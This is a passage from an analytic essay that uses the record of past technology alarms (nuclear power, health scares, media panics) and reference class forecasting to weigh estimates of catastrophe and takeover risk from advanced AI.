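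At the historical rate of such disasters, the German closures would break even only if a disaster would cost at least €3 trillion. The world has had two in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 10,000, so ten reactors would have one every 1,000 years on average. If it cost €500 billion, more than either Belarus or Japan reported, the average loss would be €0.5 billion a year, while closing the reactors cost at least €3 billion a year. A €3 trillion loss is conceivable for an accident close to a large city, but German reactors were safer than the one at Chernobyl.

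### Whether protest made reactors safer

The low death rate comes from an industry that regulators and protesters had watched closely for decades. An industry without critics might have had a worse record, as the Soviet industry did. The Chernobyl reactor had no full containment building, the airtight shell that kept most of the radiation inside at Three Mile Island.

American regulators had begun to require containment before there was a large protest movement, so protesters can't take credit for it. They have a better claim to credit for the rules on emergency cooling. In the early 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, challenged the government's cooling standards at long public hearings, and officials then tightened them. Critics also objected that the same agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split that agency, and the Nuclear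 Regulatory Commission took over regulation in 1975.

Nobody knows how many accidents these changes prevented, but a rough calculation suggests how much preventing one could matter. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, replacing it with coal for 20 years would kill about 4,000 people, as many as the World Health Organization estimates for Chernobyl. Pressure that prevented an accident on that scale was therefore very valuable if it stopped no plants, but it did more harm than good, at least in lives, if it also led to coal replacing a dozen reactors.

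### Why costs rose, and how the learning stopped

Most technologies get cheaper as companies make more of them. Engineers describe this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. At a learning rate of 24%, each doubling brings the cost down to 76% of what it was.

Lang found that early reactors in seven countries became 24% cheaper to build with each doubling of the total capacity the world had started building. After that total reached about 32 gigawatts, each doubling made reactors 23% more expensive. Going from 32 to 512 gigawatts takes four doublings, which would have cut construction costs by two thirds on the early trend (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33) but more than doubled them on the later one (1.23⁴ ≈ 2.3).

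Supporters of nuclear power usually blame regulation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight. The more detailed evidence points to a smaller share. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering services and supervision on site, not from the reactor itself. They then broke down the cost of one component, the containment building, from 1976 to 2017:

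- Safety inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work accounted for about 30% of the increase.
- Research and redesign accounted for another 30%. A newer cooling system, for instance, needed a steel shell five times as thick.
- The rest came mostly from falling productivity on site. Building workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

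The containment building directly accounted for only 3 or 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. Some of the redesign and lost productivity was a response to safety rules, so 30% may be too low for regulation as a whole. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, reached a similar share by another method. They modelled the $1.3 billion gap between a well-run and a typical American plant of 1987, and attributed 41% of it to design and management and 22% to the regulator. But the well-run plant had to follow the same rules, so the gap excludes whatever those rules added to the cost of every plant.

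The timing also leaves it unclear whether the protests raised costs. In Lang's data, costs turned upward with plants begun in the late 1960s, before the largest protests. But companies were still building many of those plants in the 1970s, when rule changes forced them to redo finished work.

The collapse in orders made the rise in costs hard to reverse, whatever had started it. AI Impacts argues that with fewer plants under construction and fewer small experiments with new designs, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged new orders. When American companies finally began building two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, skilled workers were scarce, and the project cost more than twice its original estimate of $14 billion. South Korea never stopped building and reports that its costs fell by a third with each doubling, though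 outsiders have not audited those figures.

But continued construction wouldn't have guaranteed falling costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied four standard American designs and found that costs rose for all four while companies were still building them in numbers. For three of the designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

### Growth without reactors, and the recent reversals

In 1973 the American government expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about a fifth. The United States started and finished hardly any new reactors in the 45 years after 1978. Economic growth was probably a little slower than it would have been, and other industries kept improving. In its essay on muddling along, AI Impacts suggests that somebody in 1978 who was told how few reactors would be built might have expected to hear of a war or an economic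 collapse.

The essay uses this history to argue against the claim that stopping AI would lead to stagnation or require a worldwide police state. Rules in a few leading countries were enough to hold back reactor design almost everywhere, because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people that rarely move abroad intact. Even China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows an American design from the 1960s.

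The essay is right that a rich society can stop one industry without falling apart, but that does not make stopping it cheap.

Economic growth figures don't count the lives lost, since an economy can grow every year while coal smoke kills thousands of people. Coal and gas supplied the electricity that the missing reactors would have generated, so nobody lost power, whereas frontier AI has no known substitute.

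Several governments have recently changed their minds about nuclear power. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. In January 2026 Illinois lifted its ban on new large reactors, and Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and in January 2026 its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake. Taiwan, however, shut its last reactor in May 2025.

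These reversals owe much to expensive gas and rising demand for electricity, so they are weak evidence that the original fears were unfounded. They do show that the effects of a ban can outlast the opinions behind it, because training engineers and building a plant takes many years even after a parliament repeals the law.

### The three tests

The answers differ from one warning to the next:

| Warning | Was the hazard real? | Did restraint reduce it? | Did restraint cost less than it saved? |
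|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Yes, but much smaller than the hazard from coal | Safety rules did; closures removed a small remaining risk | Probably for the best safety rules; no for closures that led to more coal |
| Waste | Yes, with no documented public deaths so far | Slightly, though blocking repositories left fuel at the plants | Probably not |
| Weapons spread | Yes | Inspections and export controls did; blocking power plants hardly did | Probably for the controls; no for blocked plants |
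| High cost | Yes, in the United States and western Europe | It prevented some bad investments and made other plants dearer | Unclear |

The people who demanded better cooling systems and tighter export controls therefore turned out to be right, but those who wanted working reactors shut while coal plants kept running did not.

Whether opponents had good grounds depends on the date. In 1975 the industry had a short record, its regulator had a conflict of interest, and the large long-term studies linking fine particles from smoke to deaths were almost two decades away. A cautious person could reasonably have opposed a rapid expansion. By 2011 the evidence on air pollution was strong and reactors had run for decades. Germany could have closed its coal plants first. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out, perhaps because a reactor accident gets weeks of television coverage,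 while deaths from coal smoke are hard to tell apart from other deaths from heart or lung disease.

### Many plants or one system

The harm from nuclear power is roughly proportional to the number of plants. Two plants produce about twice as much waste as one and have about twice the chance of an accident, so a country that blocks half its planned reactors avoids about half the harm. Learning from mistakes also works, because even the worst accident so far left the rest of the world able to investigate it and improve other reactors.

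AI Impacts points out that AI may be different, because a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. Suppose ten companies each build such a system, and each system has an independent 50% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 99.9% (1 − 0.5¹⁰), and stopping five of the companies lowers it only to 97%. If the chance per system were 1%, stopping five would cut the total risk almost in half, from 9.6% to 4.9%, much as with reactors. But in either case nobody could count on surviving the first failure and correcting the design, so a level of control that was good enough for nuclear power might be far too weak for AI.

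This difference also limits what opponents of a slowdown can take from the German closures. Those closures were a mistake because the harm from the worst plausible accident, multiplied by its small probability, was less than the harm from the coal smoke. The comparison could favor caution for a hazard without a similar upper limit. Whether frontier AI poses such a hazard depends on the AI systems and can't be determined from the safety record of reactors.

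Closing reactors did harm mainly because of the power sources that replaced them, and that lesson applies to AI whatever kind of hazard it turns out to be. If only the most careful AI companies slowed down and their customers moved to less careful ones, the slowdown could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

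## Counts of past alarms and their biases

Genetic engineering, CFCs, leaded petrol and nuclear power are only four cases, all famous. To estimate how often warnings about technology prove false, researchers have to collect many cases and score them by one rule. They have tried this a few times. They confirmed about 5% of cases as false alarms in one count and found 42% in another, and much of that gap comes from how they chose and scored the cases.

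### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's first collection of case histories, in 2001, contained only cases in which people ignored a warning and harm followed. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, acting on a false alarm, and received none that they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 sequel. They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

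Their definition has two parts. First, regulators must have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for instance with a ban or a compulsory label. Second, later evidence must show with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took that phrase from the UN's climate panel, which used it for confidence of 67 to 95%. Their table sorts the cases into six categories:

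| Category | Cases | What puts a case there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Regulators never acted | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at one harm and left out another | Nuclear power |
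| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk would raise another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Regulators acted and the risk was absent | Saccharin |

The four confirmed false alarms are an odd group:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture arranged for extra maize planting because it expected southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the crop, as it had the year before. The blight came back but did far less damage.
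- In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think that the mechanism does not operate in people.
- From the late 1960s until the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

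The first two have little to do with restraining a technology, since those alarms led officials to do more and act faster. That leaves two confirmed cases of needless restraint, and one of them, saccharin, stayed on sale throughout.

The swine flu programme did the most harm. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, had fallen ill, one fatally, with a strain resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because recipients were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, at least five times as often as everyone else. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal.

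Even so, the vaccine was probably worth buying. The flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion, so the programme made financial sense if the chance of a repeat was above about 2% ($135 million ÷ $7 billion), or 4% if vaccination would have prevented only half the loss. Injecting everybody at once is harder to defend. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. A few members talked it over during a break and decided that distribution would take too long if they waited.

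### How the definition moves the figure

Four in 88 is under 5%, but most of the 88 cases never received a verdict of true or false. The same list yields very different shares, depending on what one counts:

| What counts as a false alarm | False alarms | Cases compared | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ones, out of everything on the list | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Confirmed ones, against real risks only | 4 | 32 | 13% |
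| Unregulated alarms as well | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Undecided cases as well | 47 | 75 | 63% |

The figure in the bottom row is surely too high. The undecided group includes mad cow disease, whose human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain, and the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

The count in the top row is too low, partly because the definition excludes any alarm that led to no regulation. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led British parents to leave children unvaccinated, but it isn't counted because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner chose this rule because they wanted to know whether precaution leads to over-regulation. A count meant to show how often alarms are false should include the vaccine scare.

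The standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to find. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. If scientists almost never declare anything harmless, many harmless things will stay listed as undecided. Mobile phones may be one of them, since a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer.

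*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), an earlier version of the study, listed the same four false alarms. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of counting but objected that the study accepted risks as real on weak grounds, such as a company having contaminated its own product or an assumption that children swallow polluted soil. He argued that such rules could classify even a nonexistent risk as real.

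Acid rain is a milder example of the same problem. An American research programme found most forests unharmed but documented damage to some sensitive ones, such as spruce and fir high in the eastern mountains. Hansen and Tickner therefore count the risk as real. The case is harder to classify for anyone who also calls an alarm false when the harm is far smaller than people claimed. Their treatment of nuclear power is less convincing. Hansen and Tickner answer critics who think people feared accidents too much by saying that reactors were also expensive and produced waste, but the price of a reactor has no bearing on whether people judged accidents correctly.

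In an article on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of the precautionary principle, called the agency's report "highly political". It complained that under this definition nothing environmentalists campaign against can count as a false alarm until a regulator acts, and that "high confidence" was a subjective judgement. The group wrongly said that the study had listed the MMR scare as undecided, but its complaint about the definition is fair.

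Even deciding what counts as one case is difficult. Second-hand smoke appears on the list three times, with the lung cancer risk classed as real, the breast cancer case as "too narrow", and the hearing loss claim as undecided. Dioxin, a toxic contaminant, has its own entry and is also the source of concern in the entries for Agent Orange, the weedkiller 2,4,5-T and the polluted town of Times Beach.

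Some alarms can't be counted as simply true or false. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect bacon and ham against botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American officials decided against a ban. In 1978 they required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to include an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Over the next 20 years the food industry cut the nitrite left in cured meat to a fifth of its earlier level without losing the protection against botulism. The episode looks like a sensible response to a modest risk, though critics have called it one of the great unfounded scares.

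### What a list of complaints can measure

The 88 cases cannot give an error rate for all warnings under any definition. Suppose a referee makes 300 decisions in a season, fans complain about 88, and video replays show that 4 of those 88 were wrong. This shows that the fans complain too much, but it shows much less about how often the referee is wrong, because nobody replayed the other 212 decisions.

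Many of the complaints about regulation came from advocates. Hansen and Tickner attribute 28 of the 88 at least partly to one pamphlet, *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American Council on Science and Health. The council has taken money from industry. Lists of this kind tend to omit warnings that everybody now accepts, such as the one about thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. They also omit false warnings that were too dull for anyone to complain about. The first omission makes warnings look less reliable than they are and the second makes them look more reliable, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

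Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but they did not count the missed warnings. The agency's first volume contained many because its editors had searched for them.

The study also gives limited support for more precaution, because a low number of needless restrictions in the past does not guarantee a low number under a more cautious policy. Hansen and Tickner themselves explain that court challenges, cost-benefit tests and slow procedures have kept regulators from acting quickly on uncertain hazards. Regulators who were readier to act would act on weaker warnings, and more of those warnings would be false.

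Collections of ignored warnings have a similar problem. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R.P. Eddy wrote *Warnings*, a book about experts whom nobody heeded. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blog, judged Clarke and Eddy better than average at picking which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how they did it.

### Scares in the news, 1948 to 1971

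Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* used a better sample. He took 31 health scares from a list of public controversies that Edward Lawless had published in 1977, so he did not pick them to suit a conclusion. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* names some of them, including asbestos, thalidomide, the pesticide DDT and cyclamate sweeteners. Mazur used old cases because a generation of further research had changed the verdict on many of them.

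According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in the magazine *Resources*, Mazur found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false. With only 31 cases, the true share of false warnings could lie anywhere between about 26% and 59%, even if the cases were a random draw from all such scares.

Mazur also asked whether anyone could have told the true warnings from the false ones early on. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those that came from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they did not appear during a run of other scares in the news. The amount of coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true, and warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were true about as often as the rest.

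That last result is relevant to AI because critics such as Burry dismiss talk of dangerous models as advertising. They may be right about the motive, but in Mazur's cases hype was no sign of a false alarm. His other two signs give mixed results for AI. Some warnings come from published research and others from executives and campaigners, and all of them now come amid many other warnings. The signs are also unreliable in single cases. Both would have counted against Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, since she wrote as a journalist and citizen, soon after well-known alarms over thalidomide and over weedkiller on cranberries.

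Mazur's verdicts are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner's table cites him as a source for seven alleged false alarms, including the cranberry scare and mercury in fish, but they did not confirm any of the seven as a false alarm. They listed mercury as a real risk, along with monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators regard as generally safe. If careful people disagree this much about the same episodes, adding more cases won't by itself produce an agreed base rate.

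### Panics over new media

Radio, comics, television and social media have all alarmed parents in much the same terms. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, recalls Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

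1. A new technology spreads, and people link it to whatever already worries them about the young.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology.
4. Before they have learned enough to guide policy, people start to worry about something newer.

This pattern weakens public alarm as evidence of danger. If people worry about every new medium, harmful or not, their worry has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally probable whether or not the danger is real. It should therefore leave the odds of danger unchanged, so it isn't evidence of safety either.

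Orben gives no figure for how many panics proved false. Such a figure would be hard to get because, as she describes in her fourth stage, researchers often moved on before they had settled the question. Fears also fade as people get used to a technology, whether or not the fears were justified. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study, reports that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. The disappearance of an old fear is therefore poor evidence that the fear was mistaken.

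*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) extends the argument to AI, noting that people saw portable cameras, and later drones, as threats to privacy before getting used to them. It concludes only that at least some present concerns about AI may fade too. That is plausible for complaints about manners and privacy, but the warnings of catastrophe behind calls for a slowdown need a different comparison.

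### Valuable technologies and successful protests

AI Impacts looked for cases in which people held back from a technology despite strong reasons to pursue it. One was geoengineering, which might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Opponents object that it hasn't been shown to be safe, but as long as they block the research, nobody can count that warning as right or wrong.

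Another of its cases is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had won approval by the usual route. A British team then exposed 36 young volunteers to the virus in 2021, and none became seriously ill. That sample is too small to rule out a rare bad outcome, but the delay looks like a serious mistake.

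AI Impacts observes that regulators take the blame when they approve something harmful but get hardly any when they hold up something good. A list of health scares would not include the second mistake, so counts can miss the costs of caution as well as its benefits. AI Impacts chose its cases because so much value was at stake, so they can't show how often caution is a mistake. It also questions how tempting an earlier vaccine was, since a drug company could not have captured most of the benefit.

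Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, asked whether protest can restrain a technology that companies and governments want. For each case, Harrison estimated how many percentage points the protests had added to the chance of the outcome: 30 to 60 for the cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment, 30 to 50 for Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out, and 5 to 25 for the first bans on CFCs. Harrison acknowledges that these are guesses made after two to four hours of research on each case, and discloses having joined protests against AI.

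Harrison deliberately left out whether the protesters' fears were valid, and the list is mixed. The warning about CFCs was right, the German closures caused deaths, and the US National Academies found no good evidence in 2016 that genetically modified food was riskier to eat than other food. A movement's success is therefore not evidence that its warning was correct.

The review is more useful on the choice of reference class. Harrison rejects electricity and other general-purpose technologies as a guide to whether people can restrain AI, because lone inventors developed many of them, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI while governments compete. That is a good reason to choose a different class for that question, but the same class may not help us judge whether the fear of AI is justified.

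### Which cases get into the record

Anyone listing past alarms starts with the ones people remember. Mazur's count draws on Lawless's list of public controversies, so it omits alarms that never became controversial. A reviewer of Mazur's book, quoted by the bookseller Booktopia, pointed out that no comparable study exists of warnings that went unhyped and unheeded and later proved true. Averted dangers can also be miscounted as false alarms. One of the 88 alleged false alarms was the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed.

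The dates a count covers also affect its result. Starting in 1945 instead of 1800 leaves out railways and power looms and gives far more weight to nuclear weapons and synthetic chemicals. Mazur's period ends just after the United States set up its Environmental Protection Agency. Regulators have since required tests of many products before sale, so warnings in the news today may concern subtler hazards than those of the 1950s.

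The date on which alarms are judged can matter even more. Anyone judging the alarm over leaded petrol in 1930 would have called it false. Suppose that 50 of 100 warnings are right, but the damage builds up slowly. Ten years later, researchers have cleared 40 of the 50 harmless products but confirmed only 10 of the 50 dangerous ones. False alarms would then make up 80% of the 50 settled cases, although only half of all the warnings were false. The bias can also run the other way, as it probably did with the 88 cases, where harmlessness was harder to prove than harm.

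### A record that only survivors can keep

Nobody can record a warning of human extinction that came true. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to underestimate such risks. They write mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions. Their example works like this if one imagines 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a given period and a 10% chance that its people survive one:

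1. On 500 planets there is an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them.
2. On the other 500 there is none, and everyone survives.
3. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have an eruption in their past, which is about 9%.

Survivors who put the chance of an eruption at 9% would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody ever lived through an eruption, every surviving population would have a history without eruptions, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should place "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that nobody survives. Elmore uses the same idea to answer people who say that the world has never ended.

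Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, answers that survival is itself evidence of low risk. Suppose 1,000 dangerous planets each face a 50% chance per century of a disaster that nobody survives, and 1,000 safe planets each face a 1% chance. After ten centuries, people remain on about one of the dangerous planets (1,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1) and about 904 of the safe ones (1,000 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 904). A survivor therefore has excellent grounds for thinking their planet is one of the safe ones.

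Thomas shows that two effects cancel out for disasters that some people survive. The survivors' past contains fewer disasters than the true rate implies, but their long survival also suggests that the rate is low. The historical frequency is therefore as good a guide to the true rate as a record of tosses is to a coin's bias.

One of Thomas's comparisons illustrates the disagreement. If a researcher seeks out 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack, he has learned nothing about the diet. If he had picked the same people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Philosophers disagree about which case humanity's survival resembles. *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) defends the anthropic shadow, arguing that some of it remains for every habitable planet and that the usual objections fail.

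Thomas seems to have the better argument when a hazard has always been present at a steady rate, so Elmore's reply is weaker than it sounds. But that gives little reassurance about AI, because nobody has yet lived alongside machines far more capable than people. Years of safety without such machines are not evidence that living with them would be safe.

### The range these counts support

Of the figures here, only Mazur's comes from a list of warnings rather than a list of complaints about warnings. It suggests that about 40% of the health scares that became public controversies in mid-century America were false, with a range of 25% to 60% when allowing only for chance. The 88 cases can't narrow that range. The broader ways of counting them give 35% and 63%, but people compiled that sample to show that warnings are false.

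A quarter to three fifths is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a new warning of the same kind, about a product that may harm people's health, will prove right. This range contradicts both the claim that fears of technology nearly always prove wrong and the claim that experts' warnings nearly always prove right.

Mazur called a warning valid if the threat to health was real, which is a much lower bar than the end of civilisation, so the share of valid warnings is not an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 60% of warnings have some basis. If 1 in 50 of those turned out as badly as the most worried people feared, the rate for the worst outcome would be 1.2%, and if 1 in 5 did, it would be 12%. None of these researchers measured how often valid warnings turned out that badly, so their counts don't provide a base rate for catastrophe, and forecasters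 who want one have to use other records.

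## How forecasters use base rates to judge AI risk

Professional forecasters often start from the record of similar cases and adjust from there. This method's good reputation comes from subjects such as building costs, where forecasters have hundreds of similar cases with known results. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so forecasters have had to borrow records from elsewhere, and careful people have reached estimates that differ by more than a factor of 100.

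### A late textbook and an expensive tram

*Reference Class Forecasting* (Conversable Economist, 2023) quotes an interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes writing a school textbook on decision-making with a small team in Israel in the 1970s. The members' estimates of how long the book would take ranged from about 18 months to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on school curricula how other teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The expert had known how other teams had done when he made his own estimate, but it was as optimistic as everyone else's.

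Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this mistake the planning fallacy. People imagine the steps of their own project going roughly to plan and ignore how long similar projects took.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, showed how common the mistake is. He and two colleagues collected the costs of 258 transport projects and found that about nine in ten had gone over budget, with railways costing 45% more than forecast on average. He turned Kahneman and Tversky's remedy into a procedure called reference class forecasting:

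1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the new one.
2. Work out how far each of them went over its budget.
3. Raise the new budget by enough to have covered, say, 80% of them.

In 2004 reviewers applied reference class forecasting to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million, while the reviewers used the record of earlier rail projects to suggest a budget of £400 million. According to *Reference class forecasting*, an encyclopedia article, the line opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. The reviewers' estimate was closer than the promoters', but still much too low.

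### When one case fits many classes

A tram line clearly belongs with other rail projects. Most events are harder to place, because each belongs to many classes with different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has used the example of Greece leaving the euro, which many people expected in 2015. A forecaster could class it as a failed negotiation, a country withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency.

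With plenty of cases, a forecaster can test reference classes against each other. An insurer can check whether a driver's age or home town better predicted last year's crashes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that insurers' estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the data they use, which is acceptable for their purposes. The essay argues that no suitable reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. In its view, past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

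A record of past harm can also leave out the kind of harm that matters most. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", after the Roman poet. They propose that analysts write out many possible AI catastrophes in detail before estimating how likely and damaging each would be. This would help with dangers that nobody has thought of, but it gives up the outside view's main advantage, which is not relying on anyone's imagination.

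Another difficulty is that people use "outside view" for several different methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, complained about this in 2021 in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “Outside View”*. The term originally meant reference class forecasting. By then he had heard people use it for:

- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
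- deferring to a survey or a market
- distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction

Kokotajlo thinks each of the methods people call the "outside view" is sometimes useful, but he objects that the good record of one of them, reference class forecasting, makes the others look better supported than they are. He guessed, based on his impression from conversations, that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. He asked people to drop the term and name the method they were using.

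His advice helps with the argument from past fears. The coffee story is an analogy, which Kokotajlo likens to a reference class with lower standards. Mazur's 31 health scares are a real reference class, but for a different question. Someone who dismisses AI risk "on the outside view" may have neither in mind and mean only that the idea sounds strange.

### AI in three reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff estimated how often events in several possible reference classes led to extinction, and used each rate as a starting estimate for AI far more capable than people. He calls the work rough and warns that it involved many judgement calls. Three of his classes show how much the estimate depends on the choice of class.

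**New technologies.** Freitas-Groff searched a list of historic inventions for those that somebody at the time could have feared would wipe out humanity. None did. Under the statistical starting assumption he chose, *n* harmless inventions still leave an estimated risk of 1/(2*n* + 2) for the next one. He found about ten broad categories of threatening invention, which gives a risk of 1/22, or 4.5%. Counting inventions singly gave him about 90, which lowers the risk to 0.5%.

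The same history therefore produces two estimates that differ by a factor of about eight. Both depend heavily on the starting assumption, because the record contains no extinctions. Another common starting assumption, that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, gives 1/(*n* + 2), or 8.3% for the ten categories. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his figures as upper limits, since they don't account for anything else we know, including how long humanity has survived.

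**New weapons.** For this class, he borrowed estimates from research on biological attacks. The researchers fitted a curve to the number of deaths in past attacks and extended it to eight billion, which gave a chance of about 1 in 11,500 that a biological attack in wartime would kill everyone. No attack has come close to that size, so the estimate depends on the curve holding far beyond the data. Anyone who puts AI in this class would expect terrible harm at worst, but with survivors. They might also expect restrictions to work, since governments have banned or limited several kinds of weapon.

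One base rate comes from what happened to other species when a more capable one appeared. After humans spread around the world, about half of all species of large land animals died out. If AI affects us as we affected those animals, the starting estimate for human extinction is 50%. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight lowers the estimate to about 6%, and averaging over some 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%.

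| Class | What the record holds | Extinction risk it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies, by category | About 10, with no extinctions | 4.5% |
| New technologies, one by one | About 90, with no extinctions | 0.5% |
| New weapons | Past biological attacks, extended by a curve | 0.009% |
| More capable species, humans only | Half of large animal species lost | 50% |
| More capable species, all great apes | The same losses averaged over eight species | 6% |

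The highest figure is more than 5,000 times the lowest. The technology figures cover the ten years after an invention and the weapons figure covers a single attack, but that difference explains little of the gap.

Past encounters with more powerful human societies suggest that a group can lose control without going extinct. When Europeans colonised the Americas, disease, war and forced labour killed most of the inhabitants, but many peoples survived under foreign rule. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of minority languages as a measure, but decided against it because much of that loss happens when speakers are absorbed into other groups rather than killed. Across all his reference classes, he found that AI taking control of a large share of human resources was much likelier than extinction. His average estimates were roughly 16 to 26% for AI taking such control and 0.03 to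 4% for extinction.

Critics call this exercise "reference class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a reference class that favors its own view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low estimate. To reach a figure near 50%, for example, one has to think that AI will resemble the first humans more than it resembles a new machine or a chimpanzee. Counting past cases cannot establish this, because it is a claim about what AI systems will be like.

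When we know this little, a range may be more honest than an average, because a single number doesn't show how uncertain we are. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six.

### The 2022 tournament

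The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Tetlock, has made the most thorough attempt to find out what good forecasters think of these risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

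Because no one would survive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the institute rewarded participants on such questions for predicting what others would forecast, on the theory that careful people would converge on the truth.

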